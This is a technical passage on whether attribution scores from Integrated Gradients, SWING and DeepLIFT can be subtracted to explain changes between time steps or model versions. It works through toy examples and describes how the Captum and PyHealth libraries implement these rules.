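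The table covers scores matched by measurement. When comparing two model versions, the differences in scores add up exactly to the change in output only if the change in base value is included. The three general estimators (Kernel SHAP, sampled orders and Gradient SHAP) also need a shared background, because their value function depends on it.

| Variant | Two model versions | Two time steps | Sum of the subtracted scores |
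|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | Match g with the same baseline | Match g if the baseline is constant over time | Exact |
| Marginal, including interventional Tree SHAP | Match g with the same background rows | Match g if every row is constant over time | Exact |
| Conditional | Match g for one fixed distribution, but unused features can get credit | Generally differ from g | Exact for one fixed distribution |
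| Path-dependent Tree SHAP | Reliable between boosting rounds, misleading after retraining | Match g, written as two sets of trees | Exact |
| Kernel SHAP | Match g with shared coalitions and no feature selection | Approach g as the sample grows | Exact |
| Sampled orders | Match g with shared orders | Match g with one order for the whole stream | Exact |
| Gradient SHAP | Match g with shared draws | Match g with shared draws and constant baselines | Approximate |
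| DeltaSHAP | Comparable for the same hour and measurements | Not reusable for other pairs | Covers only the effect of new measurements |

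## Integrated Gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated Gradients needs no random sampling, and with one fixed baseline it meets every condition for subtraction. In patient monitoring, however, a patient's recent readings often seem a more natural baseline than all zeros, and a baseline taken from those readings would change from hour to hour.

### The formula and its two properties

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

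IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The partial derivative ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only feature i changes, and the integral averages this rate along the line.

In the toy model's earlier window, a = 1 and b = 3, so the line from a zero baseline consists of the points (α, 3α) for α from 0 to 1. The output ab + b changes at rate b as a moves and at rate a + 1 as b moves. Along the line, these rates are 3α and α + 1, which both average 1.5. Multiplying these averages by the distances 1 and 3 gives the familiar scores of 1.5 for a and 4.5 for b.

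The scores are linear in the model. The derivative of a weighted sum of functions is the weighted sum of their derivatives, and the same is true of integrals. The line and the factor (xᵢ − xᵢ′) are the same for every model because they depend only on the input and the baseline.

This proof fails if the path from baseline to input depends on the model. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes two such variants: one avoids regions with steep gradients, and the other follows the model's gradient. Two versions of a model then have different paths, so the difference between their scores need not equal the scores for f_B − f_A.

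For completeness, write γ(α) for the point x′ + α(x − x′). By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

dF(γ(α))/dα = Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ,

where the sum runs over all features. Integrating the right side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left side gives F(x) − F(x′). In the toy example the rate is 6α + 3, which integrates to 6.

By the fundamental theorem of line integrals, the same argument works for any smooth route between the two points. The route can change the individual scores but not their total, which depends only on the endpoints. The two model-dependent variants are therefore still complete.

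Completeness does require every part of the route to have equal weight. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that methods multiplying the gradient by a weight that varies along the line are complete only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes. With a weight of 2α, the scores in the toy example sum to 7 and 10 for the two windows, although the outputs are 6 and 8. The method is linear, so subtracting the scores still gives the method's explanation of g, but the differences sum to 3, while the output rose by 2.

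### When the gradient does not exist

The completeness proof assumes the gradient exists along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues require the model to be continuous and allow its partial derivatives to jump only on a set of inputs with zero volume. Networks built from ReLUs, units that return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, meet both conditions.

But a line also has zero volume, so it can lie entirely where the gradient is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of max(x₁, x₂) with the input (1, 1) and a zero baseline. The two features are equal at every point on the line, so neither partial derivative exists and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn therefore state the method's properties only for cases where the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line.

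Ties like this can occur in monitoring, where software fills gaps by repeating old values. If a model takes the larger of the last two readings and the second is a copy of the first, the two are equal at every point on the straight line from a zero baseline to the input.

Software will usually return scores anyway, because it assigns ReLU some slope at zero. If that slope is 0, writing the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ gives all the credit to x₂, while writing it as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives it all to x₁. The scores add up to the right total either way, but they depend on how the programmer wrote the function. Away from such ties, ReLU's kinks cause no problem. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that the scores are then the limit of the scores for smoothed versions of the network.

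### What the axioms add

Path methods integrate the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only these methods satisfy linearity, completeness, implementation invariance and the null-feature property together, and that Integrated Gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features equally. Later work found counterexamples to both claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn present corrected versions.

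The first correction adds the axiom that no feature may get a negative score if moving any feature towards its actual value never lowers the output. For smooth models, a method satisfies this axiom, linearity, completeness and the null-feature property exactly when it is an average of path methods in which no feature reverses direction. Baseline Shapley averages over the paths for all n! feature orders, and Integrated Gradients uses a single straight path.

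The second correction requires that scores stay the same when a feature's units change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among methods that use a single, never-reversing path, only Integrated Gradients meets this requirement and also treats interchangeable features equally.

Subtraction needs none of these extra axioms, which matter for how a method divides an interaction between features. For example, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both features 2 above their baselines. Shapley values give each feature half of the output, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the powers and gives x₁ 100/101.

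The null-feature property, by contrast, is essential for comparing time steps. Michiels and colleagues replace the straight line with a path based on a causal graph, so that a feature also gets credit for its influence on other features. Their method is complete, and it is linear for models that share a graph, but a feature that the model ignores can get credit through a feature that the model uses. An analyst could subtract these scores for two model versions, but could not fill in zeros for readings that have left the window.

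### Computing the integral

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at m points along the line. Sundararajan and colleagues use the points α = 1/m, 2/m, …, 1. They found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to approximately the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to add points if they don't.

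With ten points, the toy scores sum to 6.3 instead of 6 for the earlier window and 8.6 instead of 8 for the later one, so the subtracted scores sum to 2.3 instead of 2. The errors are 5% and 7.5% of the outputs but 15% of the change. Sampling the middle of each interval instead of its end gives the exact sums, because the toy model's gradient changes at a constant rate along the line.

For the endpoint rule, *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives the bound

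error ≤ L‖Δ‖² / 2m,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the line and L limits how quickly the gradient can change along it. Doubling the number of points halves the bound, and halving the length of the line divides it by four. On the toy model's earlier window, L is 1 and ‖Δ‖² is 10, so the bound for ten points is 0.5, compared with an actual error of 0.3. For smooth models, the midpoint rule does better. As *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes, its error can fall with the square of the number of points, at the same number of gradient computations.

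*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in the model's output equals the numerical error of the integral along the whole line from baseline to input. Checking the sum therefore tests the total error reliably, but errors in individual scores can still cancel.

Recent measurements show how much the gap depends on the model:

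- *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) integrates from a black image to divide an output among routes through an image network. The gap was already below 1% of the output difference with the fewest points tested, eight.
- Michiels and colleagues used 100 points on models that are linear in their inputs and found a relative gap of less than one ten-millionth. The gradient of such a model is constant, so only rounding error remains. For a neural network that reads the activity of 6,941 genes, the median gap was 0.0033 in units of the output.
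- *XU-RS* (2026) explains a measure of a language model's uncertainty relative to 128 baselines. The final calculation used 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five.

Michiels and colleagues note that linearity is exact for any number of integration points, but that subtraction also requires both states to use the same points. A monitor that adds points whenever a sum looks poor would improve its totals but lose the exact match with g.

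An average gap can also hide a few bad cases. Rajkumar and colleagues used a variant of Integrated Gradients and checked 50 explanations for each of several public server datasets. For one server, the mean gap was 0.0015, above the 95th percentile of 0.00098, so at least one of the 50 sums must have been off by about 0.01, ten times more than nearly all the others.

### A fixed baseline

With an all-zero baseline, the differences between the toy example's scores match the attribution of g and sum exactly to the change, so a monitor needs only one run per state.

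The scores are only as meaningful as the baseline, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output near zero is not enough to make a baseline good. The baseline should also contain no signal of its own. For example, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope so that an image classifier gives it a score of zero for "elephant". If that photograph were the baseline, the explanation of an elephant picture would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration.

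Kim and colleagues object that a zero baseline is unrealistic for medical records. A heart rate of zero is not a neutral value, and a straight line from zero to the patient's readings passes through records unlike any in the training data. The model's gradients there may be poor evidence of how it handles real patients' records.

They measured a related effect by removing observations from intensive-care records and scoring the result by how badly a generative model predicted it. Replacing the removed values with zeros gave an error of 0.840, compared with 0.222 for average values and 0.093 for each feature's previous value. The experiment replaced a few observations, not whole baselines, but it suggests a constant baseline of feature averages as a compromise, which is more realistic than zeros and still allows subtraction.

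### Each state's preceding window

Kim and colleagues argue that the most realistic baseline for a window is the window one time step earlier, just as previous values were the most realistic replacement. The line between the two windows stays close to real data, and because it is short, it also tends to need fewer points by the bound above.

To try this on the toy series, we add a measurement at the start, making the series 2, 1, 3, 2. The earlier window (1, 3) now has the baseline (2, 1), for which the model returns 3. The later window (3, 2) has the baseline (1, 3), for which the model returns 6.

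| State | Baseline | Score of older reading | Score of newer reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, (1, 3) | (2, 1) | −2 | +5 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Later, (3, 2) | (1, 3) | +5 | −3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |

Each baseline depends only on its own state, so a monitor can store these scores and use them for any pair of states. But subtracting the scores measurement by measurement gives +2 for the 1, 0 for the 3 and −3 for the final 2. These differences sum to −1, while the output rose by 2.

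Writing f(T) for the output on the window that ends at time T, the sum of the subtracted scores is

[f(T₂) − f(T₂ − 1)] − [f(T₁) − f(T₁ − 1)].

The two baseline outputs no longer cancel because they come from different windows, but linearity still holds. Each reading's baseline is the reading before it, whichever window it is in, so the two baselines agree where the windows overlap. The subtracted scores therefore match the attribution of g with the union window moved back one step as its baseline.

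That attribution instead explains why this change was larger or smaller than the previous one. The toy output rose by 3 in the previous step, from 3 to 6, and by 2 in this one, so the scores sum to −1. A clinician who read them as an explanation of a rising risk could conclude from the negative total that the risk was falling.

### SWING

Kim and colleagues developed Shifted Window Integrated Gradients (SWING) to keep the realistic baselines and restore the sum. It integrates along four paths, one from each baseline to each state. It averages each state's scores over the two baselines, then subtracts the earlier state's averages from the later state's.

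Call the baselines B₁ and B₂ and the windows X₁ and X₂. By completeness along each path, the scores sum to

½[(f(X₂) − f(B₁)) + (f(X₂) − f(B₂))] − ½[(f(X₁) − f(B₁)) + (f(X₁) − f(B₂))] = f(X₂) − f(X₁).

Each baseline's output is added once and subtracted once, so the baseline outputs cancel. B₁ appears in all four terms of the published proof even though the method uses two baselines, and the result is correct either way.

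Using B₁ alone for both states would also give the exact sum, as the shared baseline did for Gradient SHAP. Averaging treats the two states alike, so explaining the reverse change gives the same scores with opposite signs.

When a baseline and a state are more than one step apart, SWING also takes a path through every window between them instead of a straight line. In the toy series, the path from (2, 1) to (3, 2) goes through (1, 3).

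| Path | Older reading | Newer reading | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ to X₂: (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 2) | +3 | +2 | 5 |
| B₂ to X₂: (1, 3), (3, 2) | +5 | −3 | 2 |
| B₁ to X₁: (2, 1), (1, 3) | −2 | +5 | 3 |
| B₂ to X₁: (1, 3) throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For neighbouring time steps, the later state's baseline is the earlier state, so the last path has no length. The averages are +4 and −0.5 for the later state and −1 and +2.5 for the earlier one. Matching these by measurement gives the change attribution below, shown alongside the two alternatives.

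| Baseline | 1 | 3 | 2 (newest) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | −1.5 | −1.5 | +5 | 2 |
| Each state's preceding window | +2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| SWING | +1 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

The first and last rows both sum to 2, but each measurement has opposite signs in the two rows. A zero baseline compares the newest reading with zero, so its arrival raises the output. SWING mostly compares it with the higher reading before it, so it counts slightly against the rise. The bend in the path also matters, because a straight path from (2, 1) to (3, 2) would give the newest reading +0.25 instead of −0.5.

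The drawback is that a state's scores now depend on the other state in the pair. In the comparison above, the window (3, 2) contributes +4 and −0.5. If the next reading is 4 and a monitor compares (3, 2) with the new window (2, 4), then (3, 2) contributes +2.5 and −1.5. One of the baselines has changed, so a single stored attribution of (3, 2) can't be used for both pairs.

SWING scores for successive steps also do not add up to the scores for the whole change. Adding the scores for these two steps gives +1, −1, +0.5 and +5.5 for the measurements 1, 3, 2 and 4, while explaining the two-step change directly gives +3.5, −4, −1.5 and +8. Each set sums to 6, the full rise in output from 6 to 12.

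Some of the computation can still be reused, because each path runs through consecutive windows and is therefore a series of one-step segments. A monitor could compute the scores for each new segment once, store them, and add them to assemble all four paths for any pair, reversing the signs for any segment that a path follows backwards. The stored scores would explain hourly moves rather than states. Kim and colleagues' published algorithm instead computes the four paths separately for each pair.

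These problems don't arise when comparing two versions of a model. The paths depend only on the data, so SWING is linear in the model. An analyst can therefore subtract one version's SWING scores from the other's to see how an update altered the explanation of the same hourly change.

### Integrating from one state to the other

A simpler way to get an exact sum is to use the first state as the baseline for the second. For the toy windows, the line runs from (1, 3) to (3, 2). The older position gets +5 because its value rises from 1 to 3, and the newer position gets −3 because its value falls from 3 to 2, for a total of 2.

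These scores apply to positions in the window, not to individual measurements. They explain the change as though one reading in the older slot had risen and another in the newer slot had fallen, although no measurement changed its value and the 3 only became an hour older. Scoring positions suits questions such as "what has changed about the patient's latest blood pressure?" and has the advantage that a slot whose value stays the same gets zero. But it cannot show how much of the change came from a particular reading entering, ageing or leaving the window.

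Using the earlier input as the baseline also cannot explain a model update on a fixed input. The baseline and the input would be identical, so every score would be zero even if the two model versions returned very different outputs.

SWING is closely related to this method. Subtracting its averages by position instead of by measurement gives the same scores, 4 − (−1) = +5 and −0.5 − 2.5 = −3. This cancels the part of each path before the first state, leaving only the route from the first state to the second. For windows further apart, that route passes through all the windows in between. The preceding-window baselines therefore affect SWING's scores only because SWING subtracts by measurement.

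### Whether SWING explains changes better

Kim and colleagues compared SWING with 14 other methods on the hourly MIMIC-III benchmark that they also used for Dynamask. The model was an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. SWING reached a cumulative prediction difference of 23.87, compared with 13.42 for Integrated Gradients, and a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.17.

SWING also better identified unimportant observations. Removing the 50 lowest-scoring observations should barely change g, and the total change was 17.76 for SWING and 33.55 for Integrated Gradients. The team ran Integrated Gradients on g, but with a zero baseline this gives the same scores as subtraction, so its results also show how well reusable scores perform on this benchmark.

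The advantage is smaller over longer gaps. With time steps 24 hours apart, SWING scored 41.07 on cumulative prediction difference, while a version without the moving baselines and bent paths scored 45.82. Their correlations were almost equal, at 0.21 and 0.20. SWING was clearly ahead only on the low-scoring observations, where it scored 60.29 and the other version scored 104.05.

In the same experiment, removing the cross paths, so that each state used only its own preceding window, raised the cumulative prediction difference from 41.07 to 55.01. This version's scores are reusable but sum to the wrong total. It was somewhat worse on low-scoring observations, at 71.01. The benchmark does not measure the sum, so a method can identify influential observations well even if its scores do not add up to the change.

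The test may also favour SWING, because it replaces removed observations with previous values, which are close to SWING's baseline. If a reading equals the one before it, this replacement changes nothing, and a path between the two windows gives the reading no credit. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline can still give such a reading a high score and therefore do badly on the test.

Rajkumar and colleagues ran a test with the opposite bias, using 50 time steps with faults from a simulated stream of datacenter temperatures. For each method, they replaced up to eight of the highest-scoring readings with zero, which is the training average in their normalised data, and measured how much the change in the anomaly score shrank. The average reduction was 0.0236 for subtracted Integrated Gradients scores with a zero baseline. For SWING it was −0.0154, so replacing its highest-scoring readings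 made the change slightly larger on average.

The difference between the two methods was −0.039, with a 95% interval from −0.077 to −0.006. Kernel SHAP scored 0.0261, LIME 0.0106 and direct integration between neighbouring windows 0.0061. Rajkumar and colleagues conclude that their data do not support SWING's superiority, and they do not claim a general ranking. They trained the detector only once for this test, the time steps overlapped, and the intervals do not account for the number of comparisons. Their version of SWING also took its baselines from five time steps back instead of one.

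In both experiments, the method whose baseline resembled the test's replacement values did better. That may explain much of the disagreement, although the data, the models and the version of SWING also differed. A fairer comparison would run both methods with both kinds of replacement on the same records. For now, the evidence for giving up reusable scores is strongest for hourly changes in intensive care, where previous values are also the more realistic replacement.

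### Reusing an old explanation

AdaptiveDeltaXAI, Rajkumar and colleagues' datacenter monitor, reuses explanations in another way. It keeps showing the same SWING explanation until it computes a new one. For the temperature sensors, it does so when the anomaly score departs from its running average by more than 2.5 times the usual amount, when the inputs shift unusually fast, or when the current explanation has been shown for 60 steps.

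While an explanation is on display, the system reduces all its scores by 3% per step, which leaves them at about 16% of their original size after 60 steps. The guarantee that scores sum to the difference covers only new explanations, and the paper does not claim it for displayed ones. In one example, the anomaly score changed by 0.783 in a single step. Ten steps later, the displayed scores would add up to about 0.58 in size, even if the anomaly score had stopped changing.

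Subtracting the stored scores of two states gives a valid explanation of a new change. With caching, the operator instead sees the explanation of an old change and must judge whether it is still relevant. Caching is useful if the explanations arrive at the right times, and they mostly did. The system produced at least one new explanation during 12 of 13 simulated faults, with an average delay of 34 seconds for temperature. On three public server datasets, it covered every fault, while a fixed schedule with the same number of explanations covered 83% on average.

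Caching also reduced the average time per step from 62.6 to 9.8 milliseconds in a test of 101 time steps, during which the system computed 17 explanations. But most of the time saved is time SWING would have spent on its four paths. On the same type of processor, one run of Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline took about 13 milliseconds. A monitor that stored the previous state's scores would need one such run per time step, and all its explanations would describe the current change.

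## DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP

DeepLIFT needs only two runs of the network and one backward pass for each model state, whereas Integrated Gradients computes a gradient at dozens or hundreds of points. Kim and colleagues list DeepLIFT among the methods that allow subtraction. They are right for one network at two time steps, provided the software has a suitable rule for every operation in the network. But subtracting DeepLIFT scores between two versions of a network can show a change where there is none.

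### Reference activations and multipliers

Shrikumar and colleagues call each neuron's activation on the baseline its reference activation, and write Δ for the difference between its actual and reference activations. If a neuron x contributes C to the output's difference Δt, its multiplier is

m(x → t) = C / Δx.

A multiplier resembles a gradient, but it measures the slope over the whole step from the reference to the actual value. Two rules cover a network made of weighted sums and activation functions:

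- The Linear rule applies to a weighted sum y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and gives xᵢ the multiplier wᵢ. The constant b is the same in both runs, so it gets no credit.
- The Rescale rule applies to a function of one input, such as a ReLU, and sets the multiplier to Δy/Δx. If Δx is close to zero, DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

A chain rule combines the multipliers of successive layers by adding up all the routes from xᵢ to z through the neurons yⱼ in between:

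m(xᵢ → z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ → yⱼ) × m(yⱼ → z).

Sundararajan and colleagues give a network small enough to work through by hand, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)). For the input (3, 1) and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT produces the following.

| Quantity | On the baseline | On the input | Difference | Multiplier | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum inside the outer ReLU | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
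| ReLU(x₁) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| ReLU(x₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| x₁ | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sum inside the outer ReLU rises by 2 and the output rises by 1, so the outer ReLU's multiplier is 0.5. Multiplying this by the weights 1 and −1 gives multipliers of 0.5 and −0.5 for the outputs of the inner ReLUs. The inner ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so the multipliers for x₁ and x₂ are also 0.5 and −0.5.

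The contributions in every layer add up to 1, the rise in output. To see why this always happens, multiply the chain rule by Δxᵢ and add up over i:

Σᵢ m(xᵢ → z)Δxᵢ = Σⱼ [Σᵢ m(xᵢ → yⱼ)Δxᵢ] × m(yⱼ → z) = Σⱼ Δyⱼ × m(yⱼ → z) = Δz.

The middle step requires the contributions to each yⱼ to add up to Δyⱼ. This holds under the Linear rule because Δy is the sum of the wᵢΔxᵢ, and under the Rescale rule because the only contribution equals Δy. Applying the argument one layer at a time shows that the input contributions add up to the output's difference from its reference value, so DeepLIFT is complete, apart from rounding error, for networks of this kind.

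Shrikumar and colleagues use ReLU(x − 10) to show a problem with multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient, which would take even less computation. If x moves from 9.9 to 10.1, the output rises from 0 to 0.1, but the product of input and gradient jumps from 0 to 10.1. Subtracting the products would therefore give a score about a hundred times larger than the change in output. With a zero baseline, DeepLIFT's score rises from 0 to 0.1.

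### The RevealCancel rule

The Rescale rule can give a score of zero to a feature that the output depends on. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, the ReLU's input and output both rise by 2, so its multiplier is 1. x₁ then contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, for a total score of 0, and x₂ gets credit for the whole output of 1.

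Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It splits the change in an activation function's input into positive and negative parts, here +3 from x₁ and −1 from x₂. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 3 when added first and by 2 when added second, so its average effect is 2.5. The negative part has no effect when added first and lowers the output by 1 when added second, so its average effect is −0.5. The scores are then 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, the same as the Shapley values.

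*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* treats both rules as approximations to Shapley values at each activation function. Rescale puts all the inputs in one group, and RevealCancel divides them into two. Using more groups would approximate the Shapley values more closely, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of groups.

Rescale sometimes works better than RevealCancel. If a neuron's input is only noise below its threshold, Rescale assigns the noise a score of zero, whereas RevealCancel may assign it nonzero scores that cancel. In their DNA experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers, which detect short patterns, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer. An analyst can subtract scores computed with such a mix of rules if each layer uses the same rule in both states.

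### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues compare the network above with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, and then both networks return zero, so their outputs are equal for every input. The Rescale rule can still give them different scores.

| Network at (3, 1) | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
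| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Change if the second replaces the first | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In the second network, ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The score of x₁ is therefore 3 × 2/3 = 2, and the score of x₂ is −1.

If a hospital replaced the first network with the second, the subtracted scores would show x₁ gaining influence and x₂ gaining influence in the opposite direction, even though both networks give every patient the same output. The subtracted scores correctly sum to zero, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem.

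The two networks can share the same architecture, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + c) + d − ReLU(x₂)), with c = 0 and d = −1 in the first and c = −1 and d = 0 in the second. Retraining could turn one into the other. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that training can settle on either of two such sets of parameters, depending on how the network is initialized.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give a formula that helps explain the discrepancy. They prove that a DeepLIFT score under the Rescale rule is the feature's distance from its baseline, multiplied by a modified gradient. The modification replaces the derivative of each activation function with

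[f(z) − f(z̄)] / (z − z̄),

where z is the function's actual input and z̄ its reference input. This ratio is the function's average slope between those two values. Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient of the whole network along the line from baseline to input. The results can differ because a product of averages need not equal the average of the products.

In the second network, the outer ReLU's input dips below zero on the way from the baseline to (3, 1), so the output starts to rise only at the halfway point. Integrated Gradients accounts for this and gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT compares only the two endpoints, where the outer ReLU's input is 0 and 1, so it treats that ReLU as fully active throughout.

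Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the chain rule, which they say fails for slopes measured over a finite step. But the rule holds in the formula they print, which has a single intermediate quantity, because the intermediate difference cancels. The discrepancy can arise only when several inputs interact. A network with one input cannot have it, because completeness gives that input the entire change in output.

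RevealCancel gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, but in general its scores also depend on the network's layout. Suppose a network computes the maximum of two numbers as b + ReLU(a − b) and uses this twice to find the maximum of 3, 2 and 1, with a zero baseline. The scores for 3, 2 and 1 are about 1.67, 0.83 and 0.5 if the network compares 3 and 2 first, but 2, 0.75 and 0.25 if it compares 2 and 1 first.

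### Linearity for networks placed side by side

A method that is linear in functions must assign zero to every input when it explains the difference between two equivalent networks, because that difference is always zero. DeepLIFT can assign 0.5 and −0.5, so it isn't linear in this sense.

It is linear in a narrower sense, which is enough for subtraction. Place networks A and B side by side with the same inputs, and let a final node return αf_A + βf_B. The Linear rule gives A's output the multiplier α and B's output the multiplier β. No route through A passes through B, so the chain rule adds the two sets of scores separately:

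scores of the combined network = α × scores of A + β × scores of B.

With α = −1 and β = 1, the combined network computes the difference function g, and its scores equal the subtracted scores. An equivalent network with no connections would get scores of zero. Path-dependent Tree SHAP has the same weakness when an analyst compares two retrained sets of trees.

Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted DeepLIFT scores in a test on handwritten digits. For images of an 8, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for the digit 3 or 6 from its score for the digit 8. They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 pixels or 20% of the image, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the other digit. The log-odds moved further with DeepLIFT using RevealCancel than with Integrated Gradients or the other backpropagation methods they tested. Both sets of scores came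 from the same network, input and baseline, so the subtraction was exactly linear. The test shows that subtracted scores can find influential pixels, but it doesn't cover changes over time or between versions.

The difference function g for two time steps consists of two copies of one network, each connected to its own window of readings. A reading outside a copy's window isn't connected to that copy, so it gets a score of zero there and doesn't change the other scores. Subtracting the stored scores therefore gives the same result as running the method on g, provided the baseline is constant over time.

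For example, suppose a network returns ReLU(a + b − 2) for each window of two measurements in the series 1, 3, 2, and the baseline is zero. Between the baseline and the earlier window, the ReLU's input rises from −2 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the multiplier is 0.5 and the scores are 0.5 and 1.5. In the later window, the multiplier is 3/5 and the scores are 1.8 and 1.2. Subtracting the earlier scores from the later ones gives −0.5, +0.3 and +1.2 for the measurements 1, 3 and 2. These differences add up to 1, which equals the output's rise from 2 to 3.

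Both copies have the same layout, so a difference in their scores cannot come from a rearranged calculation. The scores may still depend on which layout the developers chose, but that layout is the same at every hour.

How far to trust the difference between two model versions' DeepLIFT scores depends on what the update changed. If retraining altered only the final weighted sum, the subtracted scores are those of a single network with the same earlier layers, whose final weights are the differences between the two versions' weights. If earlier layers also changed, some of the difference may come from a change in how the network computes its output, rather than in the output itself. Running Integrated Gradients on the same two versions is a useful check, because a shift that appears only in the DeepLIFT scores may have this cause.

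### Products of activations

DeepLIFT's original rules do not cover the multiplication of two activations. Shrikumar and colleagues left open the question of how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks, which often multiply activations. Ancona and colleagues found that, on networks with such multiplications, DeepLIFT diverged from Integrated Gradients and gave no meaningful results.

Their counterexample to completeness is ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂). The output is 2 × 1 = 2 at (3, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline. If the software uses ordinary gradients for the product, each factor gets the other's actual value as its multiplier. x₁ and x₂ then each score 2, for a total of 4, which is twice the change in output.

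The same problem arises in the toy model ab + b. Ordinary gradients count the product twice, as occlusion did, and give the same scores of 3 and 6 on the earlier window and 6 and 8 on the later one. The differences between the scores therefore again sum to 5 instead of 2.

A symmetric rule restores the sum. It gives each factor its own change multiplied by the average of the other factor's actual and reference values:

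contribution of a = (a − a⁰) × (b + b⁰)/2

contribution of b = (b − b⁰) × (a + a⁰)/2.

These add up to ab − a⁰b⁰. For the toy model with a zero baseline, the rule gives 1.5 and 4.5 on the earlier window and 3 and 5 on the later one, the same as the Shapley values.

With three factors, the scores depend on the order of multiplication. If a, b and c are all 1 and the baseline is zero, computing ab first gives a quarter each to a and b and half to c. Computing bc first gives half to a and a quarter each to b and c. Shapley values give a third to each. The scores add up to the correct total in every case. A single network always multiplies in the same order, so the order again matters more for comparing versions than for comparing hours.

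An LSTM, the type of network Kim and colleagues used for their intensive-care benchmark, computes products at every time step. It multiplies its old memory by one gate, a number between 0 and 1, and the new information by another. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute products in their attention layers, where they multiply weights computed from the input by other values that also depend on the input.

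DeepLIFT's good ranking in that benchmark is no evidence that it was complete on the LSTM, because the benchmark doesn't measure the sum.

### What Captum and SHAP do now

Captum, an explanation library for the PyTorch machine-learning framework, originally applied DeepLIFT's rules only to activation functions defined as separate layers. Its current code also intercepts many operations that a program calls directly, including products, divisions, matrix multiplications and softmax, the function that turns raw class scores into probabilities. For products and divisions of two varying quantities, it uses the symmetric rule, which is the same split that SHAP uses, according to a comment in the code.

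Captum uses ordinary gradients for operations outside its list. The list includes squares but omits cubes, logarithms, ordinary square roots, layer normalisation (which most transformers use) and PyTorch's single-call version of attention. Ordinary gradients are exact for weighted sums, but they can break completeness for the omitted operations.

The same applies to PyHealth, a library for health-care models. Its code applies DeepLIFT's rules to activation functions that act on one number at a time and uses ordinary gradients for everything else. According to a comment in the code, using ordinary gradients is equivalent to the Linear rule, but this is correct only if the remaining operations are linear.

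According to Captum's *DeepLift* documentation, the library cannot access the activation functions inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, but a developer can build a custom LSTM instead. The custom version should call its activation functions directly, because an LSTM applies them at every time step and Captum raises an error if a network uses the same activation layer more than once.

That restriction can also affect the difference function, because a wrapper that runs one model on two windows uses every activation layer twice. An analyst can avoid the problem by giving the wrapper two copies of the network, or by explaining each window separately and subtracting the results.

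Captum's rule for a softmax layer attributes the change in a class's probability entirely to that class's own raw score. Suppose two classes both have a raw score of 0 on the baseline, and the input raises only the second score, to 2. The first class's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.12, but its raw score doesn't change, so the rule gives every input feature an attribution of zero. The attributions therefore sum to zero instead of −0.38. The separate rule for direct calls to softmax also gives zero here.

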